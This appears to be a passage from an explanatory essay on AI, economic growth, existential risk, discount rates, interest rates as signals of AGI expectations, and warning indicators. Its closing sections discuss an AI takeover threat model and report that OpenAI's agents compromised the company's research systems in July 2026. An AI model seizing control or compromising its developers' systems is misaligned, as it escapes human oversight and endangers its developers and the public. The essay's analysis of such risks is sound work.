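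The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing. Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk in the model, from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite growth, but only if AI doesn't extend lives. If it does, the figure rises to 91%. Part of this result comes from the assumption that lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example where the number of births is fixed and lives double in length, Jones gets an acceptable risk of 50%.

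### Does stagnation make catastrophe more likely?

Jones's calculation assumes that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction, though it would still have nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that stagnation could leave humanity stuck for a long time with the means to destroy itself but without good defenses. Aschenbrenner reached a similar conclusion in an early model of this "time of perils", which he later developed with Philip Trammell.

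*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with an annual risk of catastrophe, δ(A), that depends only on the level of technology, A. The probability of surviving is e^(−X), where X is the sum of the annual risks. If technology stops at a level where the risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving is 37% over 1,000 years and about 0.005% over 10,000. Because X grows without limit when the annual risk stays constant, catastrophe is eventually certain.

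If technology keeps advancing, X is the sum, over all levels of technology, of δ(A) times the time spent at each level. Faster growth shortens that time. For example, if the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year during a dangerous period, the total risk is 9.5% if the period lasts 100 years, but 4.9% if it lasts 50.

This helps only if technology eventually reaches levels that are safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, even if new technology is always more dangerous in itself, because richer people will give up more consumption for safety. In one of their simulations, skipping ten years of progress raises the chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. But very slow growth may not make people rich fast enough for this to work. Their formula implies that if γ is 2 and potential consumption rises by a constant amount each year, spending on safety increases too slowly to prevent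 an eventual catastrophe.

Their argument can also reverse. Suppose the danger from technology grows in proportion to t^k, where t is time, while laws and safety tools reduce it by a factor proportional to t², and nobody can speed up that reduction. Survival is possible if k is 0.5, but if faster progress raises k to 1.5, catastrophe becomes certain. Explosive growth driven by AI could resemble this case, since parliaments and inspectors wouldn't work ten times as fast just because research did.

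The danger may also come from trying out new technologies rather than from having them. If each trial carries the same risk, as in Russian roulette, speed makes no difference and stopping is safest. If trials are more dangerous when many happen at once, because people have no time to learn from one before the next, acceleration adds risk. Good policy could offset this, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that actual policy may be far from ideal. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of Aschenbrenner's early model, concludes that the model shouldn't change people's views much.

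In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. This conclusion is a good argument against stopping growth in general, but a much weaker one for speeding up AI, because it assumes that defenses advance along with dangers. Advancing the defenses first is safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that a head start of several years for safer technologies could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near.

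### How uncertain growth changes the value of the distant future

Governments discount future benefits, meaning that they count a dollar in 2100 as worth less than a dollar today. One reason is that people will probably be richer by then. The standard formula for the discount rate is

r = ρ + γg,

where g is the growth rate of consumption and ρ is how much people prefer benefits sooner regardless of income. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, the rate is 1% under stagnation, 3% with 2% growth and 31% with explosive growth.

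The economist Martin Weitzman showed in the 1990s that when the growth rate is uncertain, one should average the present values across scenarios, not the discount rates. A benefit worth $1 million in 300 years is worth about $50,000 today under stagnation, $123 under steady growth and practically nothing if growth is explosive throughout. If the three scenarios are equally likely, the average is about $16,600, which corresponds to a single discount rate of 1.4%.

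| Years until the benefit | Equivalent discount rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.4% |
| no end | 1.0% |

The rate falls toward the lowest of the three because the other two scenarios contribute less and less to the average. Stagnation accounts for most of the present value of distant benefits, even though explosive growth accounts for most of average future income.

The economist Christian Gollier and others reach a similar result from people's caution. An extra dollar is most useful in a future where people turn out poor, so uncertainty makes it worthwhile to set more aside. If growth follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each possible rate would last for all t years, the discount rate is

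ρ + γg − ½γ²s²t.

With the 2018 survey's figures of 2.1% for average growth and 1.1 points for s, the discount rate is 2.5% over 100 years and 1.3% over 300. This decline depends on growth staying high or low for a long time. If good and bad years came independently, they would mostly cancel out, and the discount rate would be slightly lower but wouldn't keep falling over longer periods.

Lower discount rates strengthen the case for climate investment, nuclear waste storage and anything else that pays off over centuries. But they don't always make stagnation the most important scenario. If climate damage grows in proportion to the economy and γ is 1, the larger losses in a richer world exactly offset the lower value of each dollar, so a loss of 1% of output matters equally in all three scenarios.

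### What interest rates suggest about AI

Economists can use the same formula to infer what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that people who expect to be much richer will save less and borrow more, which pushes up real interest rates. At 30% growth, the formula gives a real rate of 31%. Expecting extinction would also raise rates, because people would have no reason to save. Stock prices are a less useful signal because the prospect of extinction would lower them, while the effect of rapid growth is unclear.

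They tested the link with growth using inflation-linked government bonds. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap heavily, so there are fewer independent cases than it seems, but the paper's other tests also support a link.

When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so they concluded that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. Rates have risen a lot since their low point. The 30-year US real yield rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to 2.61% in December 2025, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2025). At an auction in August 2026, the yield was the highest since the Treasury resumed selling such bonds in 2010, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening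 gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). By 23 November it had reached 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

The yield on a 30-year bond averages interest rates over the bond's whole life and across all possible outcomes, so a yield of 3.19% is compatible with some chance that rates will later reach 31%. Suppose the real rate is normally 3%, but explosive growth might begin in 20 years and raise it to 31% for the bond's last ten years. The table gives the yield on a bond that makes a single payment at the end of the 30 years.

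| Chance that explosive growth begins in 20 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Present yields are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within 20 years. They can't show whether investors give it a 10% chance, because that would raise yields by only a third of a percentage point. Ten-year real yields rose by almost that much in four trading days in November 2026, which another *US-Anleihen* article attributes to expectations of tighter Federal Reserve policy.

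Other causes can explain much of the recent rise in yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) finds that real yields jumped after the US tariffs of April 2025 and after the start of the Iran war. Nominal ten-year yields rose from 3.96% just before the war to 5.36% in October, and *AI gloom revives the spectre of stagflation* (2026) attributes the rise to energy prices, worries about public finances and the AI boom. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that AI companies are also borrowing heavily. This borrowing can raise interest rates now, whatever investors believe about growth in 2050.

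Market reactions to AI news are hard to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around 17 releases of new AI models. This is usually taken to mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts, but Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, think that may not be the whole explanation. More uncertainty about growth, for example, would also lower rates. Yields also fell in October 2026, when investors became gloomier about AI and the shares of AI companies dropped, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). If good and bad news can both lower yields, short-term movements are a poor guide to investors' long-term beliefs.

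Some critics doubt that rates would reveal these beliefs. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* argues that investors can't get rich by betting on imminent transformative AI, because by the time they collected their winnings they would be dead or so rich that the money hardly mattered. Those who expected it would just spend more, and there may be too few of them to move the market. The objection is serious, but large investors could still profit if bond prices fell years before the AI arrived.

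Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept a related point, that interest rates might not rise if AI kept creating new goods that made extra money as valuable as before. They also note that growth that enriched everyone equally wouldn't change how much people save if they care only about their income relative to others. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI have a reason to save more, which lowers rates.

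A real yield of 8 or 10% without a war or a debt crisis would be a good reason to prepare faster, but yields near 3% don't justify a failure to prepare. Nor do they suggest that investors expect stagnation soon, since that expectation should push rates down. But the longest of these bonds mature in the 2050s, before the central population projections imply any sustained decline.

### Scenarios and warning signs

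Scenario planning replaces a single forecast with a few detailed possible futures. Planners work out what each future would mean for their decisions, choose actions that would work reasonably well in all of them, and decide in advance what evidence would make them change the plan.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model two scenarios for wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can rise forever if there is always some work too complex for machines, but they collapse once machines can do everything. A government could prepare for both by designing income support now and expanding it only if wages began to fall.

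O'Neill and colleagues compare five published views of income per head up to 2050, ranging from modest growth to an intelligence explosion and human extinction. They attribute most of the differences to assumptions about AI, since AI researchers tend to expect AGI while economists extrapolate from recent models. Karger and colleagues found instead that economists still disagree about AI's effects when they assume the same AI capabilities. A useful set of scenarios should therefore vary both the capabilities and their effects.

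O'Neill and colleagues would also change the goal. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will produce AI that pursues growth at people's expense, and they propose caps on resource use. Caps would limit explosive growth directly, but only if they were enforced almost everywhere. If they also slowed the development of defenses, they could prolong the dangerous period that Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe.

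Different indicators would give warning at different times.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | Faster AI progress ahead | Other research may stay slow |
| Share of all tasks that machines do | How much human work still limits output | Tasks are hard to count |
| Production of chips, robots and power stations | How fast machines could multiply | An investment boom can collapse |
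| Long-term real interest rates | What investors expect | Wars, public debt and central banks move them |
| Births and numbers of human researchers | A slowdown in ideas | Machines may replace researchers |

An indicator is most useful if planners decide beforehand how they will respond to it. For example, a finance ministry might decide to start shifting taxes from wages to capital if machines took over 10% of the tasks still done by humans in each of two consecutive years. Without such a rule, officials could easily spend several years arguing about whether the change was real.

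### Why growth statistics could give warning too late

The table leaves out GWP because AI could do great harm before economic growth changes. To raise world output by 30% a year, AI would have to transform farming, building, transport and medicine, which requires robots, power stations and the cooperation of millions of businesses. Attacking a power grid or releasing an engineered virus requires far less. As Jones argues, AI held back by weak links could add little to output and still do great damage.

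This gap between ability and output matters most if AI systems might take control from people. They might need access to computers, money, weapons or political influence to do so, but they wouldn't need to make the economy grow first. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers the possibility that an AI system's values become fixed before anyone notices that they are dangerous. Growth could still be 2% a year at that point, and a rise to 30% afterwards would come too late to serve as a warning.

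Smaller incidents already show that growth figures reveal little about control. Nobody could have detected from US output, let alone GWP, that OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's research systems in July 2026.

A rise in GWP can also be a false alarm, because replacing storm damage or building data centers that later stand idle adds to measured output without making AI more dangerous. GWP also covers the whole world, so a rapid change in one country or company can be hard to see in the total. A laboratory that doubled its research capacity every month would barely affect GWP until the laboratory was very large.

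GWP is still a reasonable guide for decisions about pensions, debt or energy supply, which depend on how much the world produces. Decisions about guarding AI systems need different evidence, such as what the systems can do without supervision, what they have access to, and whether people can reliably stop them.
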